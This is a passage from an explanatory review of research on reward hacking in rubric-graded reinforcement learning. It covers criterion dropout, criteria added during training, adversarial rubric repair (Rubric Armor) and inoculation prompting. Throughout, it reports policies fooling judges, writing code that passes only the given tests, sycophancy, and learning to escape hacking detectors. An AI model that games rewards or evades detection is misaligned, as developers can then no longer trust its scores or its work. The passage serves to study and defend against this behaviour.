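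Rubrics often contain criteria that reward the same thing, which makes dropout less effective. At a dropout rate of 50%, two such criteria are both dropped only a quarter of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together. It raised the stronger judge's score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points across three model sizes and both subjects.

Almost all of these results come from single runs, and the one repeated comparison was inconsistent, which is a reason for caution. With half the criteria dropped, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 26.2% on medical questions in the first run and 23.1% in the second. It scored 23.2% without dropout, so the second run showed no benefit. Block Dropout scored 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in the later pair of runs but 1.1 points lower in the earlier pair. The larger model's gains of six to seven points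 on science questions are more convincing.

Dropout needs no extra judge calls, because the judge still grades all the criteria in one call. Block Dropout only adds a step before training that groups the criteria once. But dropout can't add a criterion that the rubric lacks.

The paper also tested the opposite approach, giving more weight to the criteria on which responses differ most. This method, POW3R, ended with a medical score of 27.0% and wrong credit of 42.2%, both worse than with no change. The paper tested a simplified version in a single run, but the result is relevant to DVAO, which also treats high variance as a sign of a useful reward. Scores on a criterion can vary because the policy is learning the task, but also because it is learning to fool the judge.

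### Adding criteria during training

Developers can also change a rubric's criteria as the policy changes. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), Rezaei and colleagues compare the policy's current responses with a reference model's and use a language model to turn the differences into new criteria. They report improvements of up to 8% over training with fixed rubrics. *DR Tulu* (2025) applies a similar idea to models that search the web and write long research reports. It compares several of the policy's answers to the same question and adds criteria during training, including negative ones that penalize observed exploits.

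Both methods can respond to problems that nobody anticipated, but they need extra model calls throughout training. They also react only to behavior that the policy has already produced, and by then training may have begun to reinforce the exploit. If the exploit has spread to every response, comparing the policy's answers with one another may no longer reveal it, although a comparison with a reference model still could.

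*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a further step in which models develop their own rubrics as they train. This could keep the criteria up to date without human work, but a model could write criteria it already satisfies.

### Attacking the rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for gaps in a rubric before the policy can exploit them. One language model writes an answer that should satisfy every criterion but fail the task, and the judge scores it. If the answer earns full marks, a second model, which can't see the rubric, checks whether the alleged defect is real and serious. A third model revises the rubric, and the method accepts the revision only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer approves the change.

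In one example, the task is to name the capital of France. The original rubric checks only whether the answer is Paris, so a response that names Paris but places it in Asia earns full marks. The repaired rubric also checks the additional claim.

The attack and repair steps alternate for up to seven rounds and stop early after three rounds without a change. Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of responses in which one was known to be better. The repaired rubrics gave the better response the higher score 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the original rubrics and 74.0% for the best competing method. The attacking model has to write an actual bad answer, since the repaired rubrics were right only 71.7% of the time when it just described possible defects.

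The gain did not come from much longer rubrics. On one set of benchmarks, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.36 to 4.66. Each criterion must also test a single requirement. This might help with the most common judging error that Mahmoud and colleagues found, which was giving credit when a response met only part of a criterion.

Yang and colleagues then used the rubrics to train three models on 2,000 user requests. The table shows how often a judge preferred the models' answers to those of a fixed reference model, after correcting for length.

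| Rubrics used in training | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 15.6% | 28.9% | 40.0% |
| Original rubrics | 18.2% | 30.2% | 41.7% |
| Best competing method | 22.8% | 32.4% | 42.2% |
| Repaired rubrics | 24.3% | 33.6% | 42.4% |

Repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of the 15 comparisons across benchmarks and models, and the highest average scores on medical questions from outside the training data. But this is indirect evidence about hacking, because Yang and colleagues did not track whether the training score and a stronger judge's score diverged over time, and better rubrics can improve a model without making it hack less. The training judge, GPT-4.1-mini, and the final judge, GPT-4.1, are also closely related and may share weaknesses.

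Repairing a rubric takes several model calls per round, but developers do this only once, before training. For more than half of the prompts, repair stopped after three consecutive rounds without a change, so later rounds added little. However, an error by the model that confirms defects can end up in the rubric, which might then penalize good answers.

As in other audits, the attacking model may miss the bad answers that the policy would produce. Criteria added during training address the policy's real answers, but only after it has produced them. Developers could use both methods, and dropout could still make the remaining flaws harder to exploit.

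### Telling the policy that the exploit is allowed

Penalties based on a hacking detector can suppress hacking, but they may also teach the policy to escape detection. Inoculation prompting leaves the reward unchanged and alters the training prompt instead. Developers explicitly request or permit the unwanted behavior during training, then remove that instruction afterward. They hope the model learns to hack when told to, rather than in general.

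In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers and colleagues (2025) used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. Some of their examples solved programming problems with code that worked only for the given tests. When the training prompt asked for such code, the model was less likely to write it later under an ordinary prompt, and it still learned most of the intended skill. Prompts that elicited the behavior more strongly before training tended to work better.

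In reinforcement learning, the policy produces its own training examples, so telling it that hacking is acceptable can make the exploit more common from the start. Prime Intellect tested this kind of permission on two models and got opposite results. When MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used such a prompt during training, their models still hacked the training tests in over 99% of cases, but the prompt reduced misbehavior on unrelated evaluations by 75% to 90%.

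Inoculation may therefore limit the wider harm from hacking, but it doesn't make the training score more accurate. The policy can still learn the exploit instead of the task, so developers who want better answers still have to fix the reward.

*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (2025) tests a way to avoid this problem with two prompts. The policy generates responses under a prompt that discourages the exploit, which should keep the exploit rare. The trainer then updates the policy as if it had generated them under a prompt that permits the exploit. In the paper's experiments, the method reduced sycophancy and code written to pass faulty tests, even though the flawed training signal stayed the same. The method relies on the policy following the first prompt, which small models may fail to do, as happened with Prime Intellect's ban on metals.
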